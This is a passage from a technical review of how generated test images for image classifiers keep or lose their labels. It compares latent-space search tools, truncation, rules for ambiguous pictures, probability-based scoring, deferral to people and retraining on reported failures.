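| ImageNet, pizza | 122 of 170 (72%) | 122 of 179 (68%) |
| All tasks | 271 of 490 (55%) | 363 of 687 (53%) |

House numbers are the exception, and the diffusion model accounts for nearly all of the drop. The number of its valid house numbers that kept their label fell from 15 of 26 (58%) with the smaller step to 4 of 22 (18%) with the larger one. A smaller share of its pictures was valid, too, so the confirmed failures fell from 15 of 66 reported to 4 of 95. A drop that large in the share of confirmed failures would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 comparisons, so it is unlikely to be due to chance even though it is the most extreme of 15 combinations of generator and task. On CIFAR-10, the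 share of the same model's valid pictures that kept their label rose from 62% to 69%.

The starting step matters less than it seems because the search doubles it after every stalled round, so a smaller step reaches the size of the larger one after three or four such rounds. If the nearest crossing is far from the seed, many small steps end as far away as a few large ones. A small step mainly prevents the search from overshooting the boundary.

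Small steps also made the search slower. With the smaller step, the diffusion model needed an average of 131 rounds per house number instead of 13. At 25 pictures per round and about 1.2 seconds per picture, each search took more than an hour instead of about seven minutes. The smaller step led to 715 reported failures and the larger one to 1,104. People would have to check about 2.6 pictures per confirmed failure with the smaller step, only slightly fewer than the 3.0 with the larger one.

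A limit on the total distance is stricter than a limit on each step. For Feature Perturbations, Dunn and colleagues combine all the changes to the generator's internal values into one vector and require its length to stay below a chosen ε. They add no penalty to enforce this limit during the search, because the changes start at zero and, in their experience, grow slowly enough. They don't measure how many more labels a tighter limit would preserve.

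### Pulling vectors towards the average

Truncation replaces a latent vector w with

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

where w̄ is the average latent vector. A ψ of 1 leaves the vector unchanged, and a ψ of 0.6 moves it 40% of the way to the average. Pictures usually become more realistic as ψ falls, because the generator has had the most practice near the average. They also become more alike, since the difference between any two vectors shrinks by the same factor ψ.

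Merabishvili and colleagues tested truncation with the type of StyleGAN that Mimicry uses. They generated a picture of a chosen class from a random vector, checked that the classifier recognised it with enough confidence, and applied truncation. They then blended the truncated vector with one from a rival class, using a binary search to find the smallest amount of blending that changed the classifier's answer. They kept the result only if it was very similar to the truncated picture on two automatic measures. For each setting, they collected 25 results and had people judge them. The table shows their figures for MNIST. Diversity is the average perceptual distance between accepted pictures, calculated from a neural network's internal values.

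| Truncation | Accepted by people | Diversity | Random vectors used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ψ = 1) | 11 of 25 (44%) | 0.194 | 504 |
| ψ = 0.9 | 12 of 25 (48%) | 0.224 | 518 |
| ψ = 0.8 | 16 of 25 (64%) | 0.215 | 461 |
| ψ = 0.7 | 14 of 25 (56%) | 0.190 | 549 |
| ψ = 0.6 | 20 of 25 (80%) | 0.152 | 455 |
| ψ = 0.5 | 17 of 25 (68%) | 0.143 | 448 |
| Adaptive | 15 of 25 (60%) | 0.252 | 161 |

Between no truncation and ψ = 0.6, acceptance rose from 11 to 20 out of 25 pictures (44% to 80%), and diversity fell by about a fifth. The difference in acceptance has a p-value of about 0.02, but 0.6 was the best of five values, and acceptance did not rise steadily. On CIFAR-10, the increase was smaller, from 13 to 17. FashionMNIST left little room for improvement, because people accepted 23 of its 25 pictures without truncation.

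The same two assessors saw each picture with the name of its source class and answered yes or no to whether it was a valid example of that class. They didn't know the truncation level, which protects the comparison from bias. But they discussed every disagreement until they agreed, so the final verdicts are not two independent opinions. The paper doesn't report who the assessors were or how often they disagreed at first.

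Ambiguous pictures can pass this question, as they can the yes-or-no question in the HyNeA survey, so the 80% is the share of pictures that could plausibly show the source class. The share that people would assign to that class without a hint may be lower.

Truncation probably helps mainly by improving the starting picture. Each result had to closely resemble the truncated picture it came from, so if people couldn't recognise the result, they would probably have had trouble recognising the starting picture too. Truncation would therefore do much less to stop a search from going too far than to prevent bad starting pictures.

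Truncation also doesn't tie a picture to its class. In their second method, Merabishvili and colleagues dropped the blending and simply lowered ψ until the classifier's answer changed. The assessors accepted 19 of the 25 resulting digits as the source class. But if a move towards the average can change the classifier's answer, it may sometimes change what people see. The risk should be greater if the average covers all the classes, because that average belongs to no particular class and truncation then brings the 5s and 6s closer together by the same factor as everything else. A separate average for each class would avoid this.

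The adaptive setting in the table lowers ψ separately for each vector and stops once the starting picture is acceptable. It gave the most varied digits and needed by far the fewest random vectors, but it achieved less than half of the gain in acceptance. On CIFAR-10, people accepted no more of its pictures than of those made without truncation.

### Covering a bounded region

*CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) also restricts the latent region, but it covers the region systematically and doesn't use the classifier's scores to choose where to look. It divides each latent dimension into 20 intervals of equal probability. Its VAE for MNIST has nine dimensions, which gives 20⁹, or 512 billion, combinations of intervals. Following a method from ordinary software testing, it requires only that every combination of intervals for any three dimensions appears in at least one test picture.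 There are 84 ways to choose three dimensions and 8,000 combinations for each, so there are at most 672,000 combinations to cover. Each picture covers 84 of them, and about 15,000 pictures are enough.

A second limit controls how typical the pictures are. The distance of a normally distributed vector from the centre follows a known distribution, so Dola and colleagues can calculate how rare each distance is. They generated one set of pictures from the region that contains the central 99% of the distribution and others from rarer regions, the rarest of which contains about one vector in 10,000.

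These pictures have no seed, and the VAE takes no class as input, so they have no expected label. The study counts a fault when two classifiers trained on the same dataset assign them different labels. On MNIST, this happened for 768 of 14,658 pictures (5%) from the central region and 3,145 of 16,073 (20%) from the rarest region.

Even the central region seems to contain many unclear digits. The two classifiers correctly classify 99.05% and 98.53% of the MNIST test set. They can disagree only when at least one is wrong, so they disagree on at most 2.4% of these real digits, less than half their disagreement rate on the generated digits. Some of the extra disagreement may come from imperfect decoding. But the central region also includes the borders between digit classes, and a method that covers the region evenly will generate pictures from those borders.

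The fourfold rise in the rarest region could mean that classifiers handle unusual handwriting badly, or that unusual vectors decode to unclear pictures. Dola and colleagues checked realism with three automatic measures and by looking at samples themselves, but only in the central region, and they didn't ask people to label the rare pictures. A survey of the field, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), notes that methods of this type often have trouble keeping their pictures meaningful when they manipulate a latent space. On FashionMNIST, the rate of disagreement hardly depended on the region, rising only from 24% to 27%.

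### One short step towards another class

LATTE, the tool by Duan and colleagues, limits how far a picture can move towards another class. It encodes the seed as a vector z and a real picture from another class, called the anchor, as a vector a. It divides the line between them into ten equal parts and, by default, moves three parts along it:

z′ = z + 0.3(a − z)

LATTE then replaces each piece of the new vector with the nearest entry in a codebook that the generative model learned in training, and decodes the result. It takes only this one step, so it can't keep changing the vector until the classifier misclassifies the input. It makes many tests from one seed by using many anchors.

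Duan and colleagues used DINOv2, a network trained without labels to represent images, to measure how far the pictures had moved from their seeds. They defined drift as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the representations of a picture and its seed, so drift is 0 if the two point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The table shows the average drift for each tool.

| Dataset | LATTE | SINVAD | Mimicry |
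|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.112 | 0.135 | 0.159 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.103 | 0.124 | 0.142 |
| ImageNet | 0.066 | 0.093 | 0.114 |

LATTE has the lowest average drift from the seed on all three datasets, but drift varies a lot between individual images. On MNIST, the standard deviation is about 0.05 for LATTE and 0.06 for SINVAD. If drift is roughly normally distributed, a random LATTE digit is closer to its seed than a random SINVAD digit only about 62% of the time.

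Duan and colleagues also varied the step length from one to five parts of the line. Longer steps caused more failures and more drift. The number of failures began to level off after three or four parts, while drift kept rising, to about 0.29 on MNIST at five parts. They chose three parts as a compromise, but neither the failure count nor the drift measures where people's labels change.

Nobody labelled LATTE's pictures, so we can't tell how many of them had lost their class at an average drift of 0.112. Drift may have the same weakness as pixel distance. Opening the loop of a 9 may hardly affect the representation, while thickening every stroke may affect it much more. DINOv2 is also a general-purpose network, and it might place all white digits on black backgrounds close together. To interpret the 0.112, we would need to know the usual distance between two real 9s and between a 9 and a similar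 4. If a 9 is often closer to a similar 4 than to another 9, low drift is weak evidence that the label still holds. Because 0.112 is an average, a minority of pictures may also have moved much further.

The short step doesn't keep LATTE away from the classifier's boundary, either. On MNIST, the classifier's scores were more evenly spread on LATTE's pictures than on those from SINVAD and Mimicry, even though LATTE, unlike those tools, doesn't target the boundary.

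Testers could calibrate drift by comparing its values for the confirmed failures in Maryam and colleagues' survey with those for the valid pictures that didn't keep the expected label. If drift were clearly lower for the confirmed failures, testers could use it to limit the search. If the two groups' values overlapped heavily, a strict limit would discard many genuine errors and still let through pictures of the wrong class.

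### What a tighter search misses

The safest way to preserve a label is to change very little. DLFuzz's faint noise kept 99% of the labels on MNIST, but such noise can reveal only that a classifier is too sensitive to noise. Dunn and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by whether the background was snow or grass. To expose this fault, a search has to replace the snow with grass, which changes far more pixels than the usual limits allow. Feature Perturbations visibly changed the background in the direction that exposes the fault in 68% of the searches that began with a wolf and 36% of those that began with a husky.

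Restraints that favour typical pictures can also hide faults. Another classifier told oranges from lemons by whether the picture had leaves. Searches that began with an orange removed the leaves 69% of the time, but searches that began with a lemon added them only 11% of the time. Dunn and colleagues think the generator rarely produces lemons with leaves. Truncation would probably make such pictures even rarer.

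They also tried to show that larger changes find different faults in ordinary classifiers. They collected pictures that had fooled a very accurate ImageNet classifier and tested them on two other classifiers trained to resist pixel changes. The two classifiers were right on 56% and 53% of the pictures with altered pixels, but on only 27% and 24% of the pictures from Feature Perturbations.

Lost labels could explain part of that gap, because the test counts a correct answer as wrong when the picture's class has changed. In the group's earlier survey, about a fifth of the pictures changed class. If the same share did so here and all of them counted as errors, we would expect accuracies of about 45% and 42%, so most of the gap would remain. The evidence is weaker for pictures that had fooled an older classifier, ResNet50, where lost labels might account for most of the difference. The resistant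 classifiers were right on 36% and 32% of the pixel-changed versions of these pictures. The same correction lowers those figures to 29% and 26%, and the measured figures were 25% and 22%.

Riccio and Tonella propose dividing the work between the two kinds of tool. A generative model would first produce new pictures, an automatic filter would remove the invalid ones, and a tool like DLFuzz would then add faint noise to the rest until the classifier fails. Automatic filters don't check labels, so people would still have to label each new picture, but only once, before any search. Every noisy version could then safely inherit that label. Noise alone would not expose the fault with the wolves. But if a new picture happened to show a wolf on grass and the classifier called it a husky, the human label would confirm the failure without a search.

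## What should count as a failure when two labels are defensible?

Restricting the search reduces the number of ambiguous images but doesn't eliminate them, so testers need a rule for those that remain. For example, a search might start from a clear 5 and produce an image that 55% of people call a 5 and 45% call a 6. A study that keeps the seed's label will report a failure if the classifier outputs 6, although nearly half of people would also call the image a 6. The table shows how this and other rules treat three possible outputs.

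| Rule | Answer 5 | Answer 6 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the seed's label | Correct | Failure | Failure |
| Exclude ambiguous pictures | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| Require the same answer as on the seed | Pass | Failure | Failure |
| Require agreement with a second classifier, which says 5 | Pass | Failure | Failure |
| Accept either label | Correct | Correct | Failure |
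| Require a warning if the label is unclear | Failure without a warning | Failure without a warning | Failure without a warning |

### Leaving the picture out

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any image that unambiguously showed either a bird or a bicycle. An attacker would win if the classifier confidently gave the wrong label. The images wouldn't have to resemble any labelled original, so people would have to judge every one. According to the project's web page of the same name, the contest would begin once a warm-up round with fixed attacks had been conclusively solved.

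At least three judges would look at each image and say whether it contained a bird and whether it contained a bicycle. They could answer "definitely" only if they were also confident that no other judge would say the opposite. One unsure judge was enough to reject the image.

The condition about other judges greatly affects our example. If three people simply named the digit, all three would say 5 about 17% of the time and 6 about 9% of the time, so the picture would pass as unambiguous about a quarter of the time. Under the contest's wording, someone who sees a 5 but realises that others might see a 6 should reject the picture.

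Repeated attempts make a simple vote even less reliable. Suppose the classifier answers 6 on ten pictures that are all split like the example. There is an 84% chance that at least one will get three votes for 5 and count as a clear error. A search that returns thousands of pictures is even more likely to produce one. Brown and colleagues would let defenders appeal against an image they found ambiguous, and a review board would then collect more judgements or decide for itself.

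In *DiffGAN*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) also excluded ambiguous pictures, but less strictly. Their tool searches a GAN's latent space for images that two classifiers label differently. Three evaluators judged samples of these images and were told to reject even blends of two digits. A picture needed only two of the three votes to count as valid. If each evaluator had a 60% chance of accepting our example, it would pass 65% of the time, compared with 22% if all three had to agree. The evaluators accepted between 80% and 91% of the digits, depending on the pair of classifiers. Some rejected pictures had no digit at all, so these figures don't measure what share was ambiguous.

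Exclusion suits birds and bicycles because few pictures could pass for either, and Brown and colleagues chose the task partly because people can label it reliably. With digits, exclusion would discard more of the inputs. In Song and colleagues' survey, all five raters agreed on only about half of the generated digits, so a rule requiring unanimity would have discarded the rest, including some that were certain errors. If the classifier calls our example a 3, for instance, it is wrong whichever of the two digits the picture shows.

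### Asking only whether the answer changes

With LATTE, Duan and colleagues avoid having to decide the right label by treating any change from the classifier's answer on the seed as a sign of oversensitivity, not as a definite error. However, in these tests they start only from seeds that the classifier labels correctly, so they flag the same pictures they would flag if they assumed that each picture keeps its seed's label, and only the interpretation of the count differs.

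In our example, which answer counts as a failure depends on where the search began. The answer 6 is a failure if the search began with a 5, but the answer 5 would be the failure if the search had reached the same picture from a 6, even though people's opinions of the picture would be the same. Like any rule that relies on the seed, this one also flags correct changes of answer.

A test for consistency makes more sense if the change shouldn't affect the label. If a tester slightly brightens the background of our example, people should still be split 55 to 45, and the classifier should give the same answer as before. LATTE instead moves a picture towards another class, which can change the label. The tool in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* separates these cases. It changes features that are irrelevant to the task to check that the answer stays the same, and relevant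 features to explore the boundary.

### Comparing two classifiers

Dola et al. and Aghababaeyan et al. count a failure when two classifiers give different answers to the same picture, as do Duan et al. in some of their tests. This method requires no expected label. It also avoids a false report of failure when a search turns a 5 into a clear 6, provided both classifiers answer 6.

The method can't find errors that both classifiers share, but Aghababaeyan and colleagues publish enough figures to estimate how common these are. On the 10,000 MNIST test digits, one of their classifiers made 74 mistakes, another made 50, and the two disagreed on 82 digits. The mistakes add up to 124, but this total counts each digit that both classifiers misread two times. If they always gave the same wrong answer on those digits, they shared 21 mistakes, which is half the difference between 124 and 82. Comparing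 the classifiers would then miss 21 of the 103 misread digits, about a fifth. For two CIFAR-10 classifiers with about 93% accuracy, the same calculation gives 376 shared mistakes among 994 misread pictures, or 38%. Both counts of identical mistakes would be lower if the classifiers sometimes gave different wrong answers to the same input, and some of the official labels may be doubtful.

The comparison also flags many pictures on which neither classifier is clearly wrong. If two classifiers each have an independent 55% chance of answering 5 on our example, they will disagree about half the time. Such comparisons make testing possible when the correct label may be ambiguous or unavailable, and Duan and colleagues consider them particularly effective then, but the results are hard to interpret. Judging by their accuracies, Duan and colleagues' two MNIST classifiers disagree on at most 2.3%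 of real test digits, but they disagreed on 28% of LATTE's pictures. When two classifiers disagree on a picture that has a single correct label, at least one of them must be wrong, but nobody checked how many of the pictures they disagreed on have a single correct label.

One way to reduce such reports is to ignore small differences. For networks that output a number, such as a steering angle, Dola and colleagues count a failure only if the two outputs have opposite signs and differ by more than 5% of the range in the test data. They have no such tolerance for classifiers, so if one network scores our example 0.51 for a 5 and 0.48 for a 6, and the other does the reverse, the picture counts as a failure even though the scores are nearly identical. Requiring both networks to be confident would remove these near-ties but not every ambiguous picture, because Wei and colleagues used confident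 conflicts between networks to look for pictures that people label differently.

### Accepting either label

A tester can list both 5 and 6 as correct for our example, so that only another answer, such as 3, counts as a failure. This keeps the definite errors that excluding ambiguous inputs would discard, and the result doesn't depend on which digit the search started from.

The tester still has to decide when a second label becomes acceptable. Suppose the rule is that at least a fifth of people must choose it. An answer of 6 is then correct if 79% of people call the picture a 5 and 21% call it a 6, but it is a failure if the split is 81% to 19%, although people's opinions are almost the same. The rule also treats a classifier that gives one digit nearly all the probability the same as one that divides the probability between both digits.

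### Scoring the probabilities

Comparing the classifier's scores with the full range of people's answers avoids the threshold. A common measure is cross-entropy:

cross-entropy = −Σ hᵢ · log pᵢ

Here hᵢ is the share of people who choose class i, and pᵢ is the classifier's score for that class. Lower values are better, and the lowest possible value for our example is 0.69, which the classifier gets by giving 0.55 to the 5 and 0.45 to the 6. The table compares several predictions, first using the majority label, 5, as the only correct one, and then using the full distribution of people's answers.

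| Classifier's scores | Against the label 5 | Against the 55–45 split | Excess over the minimum of 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 for 5, 0.01 for 6 | 0.01 | 2.08 | 1.39 |
| 0.55 for 5, 0.45 for 6 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.48 for 5, 0.51 for 6, 0.01 for another digit | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 for 5, 0.99 for 6 | 4.61 | 2.54 | 1.85 |
| 0.005 each for 5 and 6, 0.99 for 3 | 5.30 | 5.30 | 4.61 |

Scoring against the majority label ranks the first two predictions with the confident 5 above the uncertain prediction, and scoring against the full split reverses that order. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) describes this problem in medicine, where reducing several experts' opinions to one label favours models that match that label over those that predict realistic uncertainty.

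The third row is a typical result of a latent-space search. The search reports it as a failure because of the seed's label, but the model's scores almost perfectly match how people would answer. If everyone saw a clear 5 instead, the same scores would be a genuine error, yet their cross-entropy would be 0.73, close to the 0.71 for the ambiguous picture. Testers should therefore subtract the lowest possible cross-entropy for each picture, which leaves 0.02 for the ambiguous picture and 0.73 for the genuine error.

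These scores are only as accurate as the estimate of people's opinions. If 30 people label our example, there is about a 23% chance that more of them will choose 6 than 5, even though 5 is more popular overall.

Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, separate uncertainty caused by too few or unreliable labels from uncertainty that remains because a picture lacks information. More or better labels can reduce only the first kind. They use a statistical model to draw many estimates of people's opinions that fit the labels, rather than relying on one. Across these estimates, they check how often the classifier's answer matches the most plausible label, and they call the average uncertainty-adjusted accuracy.

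We can apply this to our example, assuming that only 5 and 6 are possible and that every split between them is equally likely at the start. If 11 of 20 people say 5, the answer 5 scores 0.67 and the answer 6 scores 0.33. If 55 of 100 people say 5, the scores are 0.84 and 0.16. If 550 of 1,000 say 5, the answer 6 scores less than 0.01, although 45% of people still give it. The extra labels make it nearly certain that 5 is the more popular answer, but the image is as ambiguous as before.

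Stutz and colleagues warn that this measure can fail to account for ambiguity, and they offer another that compares sets of labels. With sets of two, a classifier that gives its two highest scores to 5 and 6 gets full credit on our example, whichever scores higher. But on a clear 5, the classifier must also match the second most plausible label, which may come from a few careless clicks.

They tested these measures on photographs of skin conditions for which dermatologists had ranked possible diagnoses from a list of 419. In one case, the two most plausible were hemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. One classifier's top three guesses included hemangioma but not melanoma, and another's included both. If hemangioma had been the only correct label, both would have been right. Under one of the statistical models, the first classifier's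 guesses contained the most plausible diagnosis in only 70% of the draws, while the second's contained it in all of them.

Across the whole test set, accuracy differed by up to 4 percentage points between the best and worst draws. The ranking of the four classifiers also changed when Stutz and colleagues compared sets of labels instead of only the most plausible label. A developer could therefore choose a different classifier depending on the measure.

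Stutz and colleagues use one reliability setting for all raters. *STABLEVAL* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, instead estimates how strict or reliable each rater is and how ambiguous each item is. In a digit survey, this could help distinguish a picture that divides most people from one that only a few unusual raters call a 6.

Classifiers trained on single labels are often too confident, so adjusting their scores may also be necessary. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) tested an adjustment that uses only majority-vote labels. On skin images, it lowered one network's calibration error to 9.3%, from 18.7% with a standard adjustment. For another network, whose confidence was a poorer guide to ambiguity, the error fell only from 17.0% to 15.5%. The study simulated nine dermatologists per image and assumed that every image of the same condition was equally confusing,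 so the results may not apply to real disagreement about individual images.

### Letting the system defer

A classifier could also be part of a system that passes unclear pictures to a person. Brown and colleagues would let a model abstain on any attack image. To prevent it from abstaining on everything, they would let it abstain on at most 20% of a private set of ordinary pictures and require it to label all the rest correctly.

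Suppose a system flags an image for review whenever its highest class score is below 0.8. If a latent-space search stops when class 6 scores 0.51, it has found an image that the system would flag, even if people clearly see a 5. To find a failure of the whole system, the search would have to continue until a wrong class scores at least 0.8. The extra changes may also make the image look less like its original class.

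Ambiguous pictures are then useful for testing the runtime monitor, the part of the system that decides when to defer. A confident answer of 5 on our example would be a monitor failure, even though 5 is the more popular label. If the monitor uses the classifier's own scores, the pictures should come from a tool that doesn't use those scores, such as AmbiGuess. Testers also need clear pictures to measure false alarms, since a monitor that flags everything would catch every ambiguous picture.

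What the system should do depends on why its prediction is uncertain. Weiss and colleagues use the example of ultrasound scans. If the prediction is uncertain because the scan shows an implant and few training scans did, a human expert can label the scan for further training. If the scan is ambiguous, a reliable probability can help the patient decide whether to have more tests. If the file isn't an ultrasound scan, the system should not make a prediction.

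Passing our example to one person won't settle which digit it is, because that person has a 45% chance of saying 6. Deferral is more useful if the person can find out more, perhaps by reading the rest of a postcode or asking the writer. If the writer meant a 6 in 45% of such cases, answering 5 is wrong 45% of the time, so finding out for certain is worthwhile if it costs less than 45% of what a mistake costs.

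### Using the pictures for retraining

Developers may want to add the reported failures to the training data, but if a search has turned a 5 into a clear 6, keeping the inherited label would teach the classifier to call a 6 a 5. In Maryam and colleagues' study, raters confirmed only a minority of the reported failures, so using all of them would add many doubtful labels.

Retraining on these failures can move the decision boundary the wrong way, as the earlier example of a path from a 5 to a 6 shows. Every failure found from the 5 gets the label 5, so retraining on it tends to move the boundary towards the 6s. That helps if the classifier had switched to 6 too early, but does harm if it had switched too late. Retraining on failures found from the 6 tends to move the boundary the other way. If a developer uses both, the training data will contain almost identical pictures with conflicting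 labels, and the boundary may hardly move.

Weiss and colleagues argue that ambiguous pictures should have the lowest priority for further training, or be left out. They recommend giving them high priority in tools that choose which test inputs developers should examine first, since ambiguous inputs are likely to be misclassified. Ambiguous pictures can still be useful in training if the aim is to improve the network's scores for each label rather than its final answer. A developer could label our example 0.55 for 5 and 0.45 for 6. Wei and colleagues and Pavlovic and colleagues found that training on people's answers brought a network's uncertainty closer to that of people.

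In a related experiment, Aghababaeyan and colleagues trained a model to predict which of two classifiers would do better on a given picture. Its predictions were more accurate when it was trained on pictures from DiffGAN than on pictures from DRfuzz, a tool that alters existing images. Their evaluators had judged a larger share of DiffGAN's pictures valid, by 1 to 13 percentage points depending on the pair of classifiers. But DiffGAN's pictures were also more varied and about four times as numerous, so the experiment doesn't show how much the higher validity helped.

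Researchers could measure the effect of human checking by retraining copies of the same classifier on three sets of equal size. The first would contain unchecked failures with their inherited labels, the second only confirmed failures, and the third unchecked failures relabelled by people. They could then compare the copies on ordinary test pictures and on new pictures found by a search and labelled by people.

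*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, includes a documentation requirement for datasets whose labels are uncertain, whether because experts disagreed or for other reasons. If such a dataset is available, developers must document whether and how they used the uncertainty in training, how they collected or estimated it, and how good the estimates are. According to the catalogue, these datasets are rare. The requirement concerns training data, but testers could keep a similar record for each reported failure, with every rater's answer and the rule they used to decide whether the result counted as a failure.
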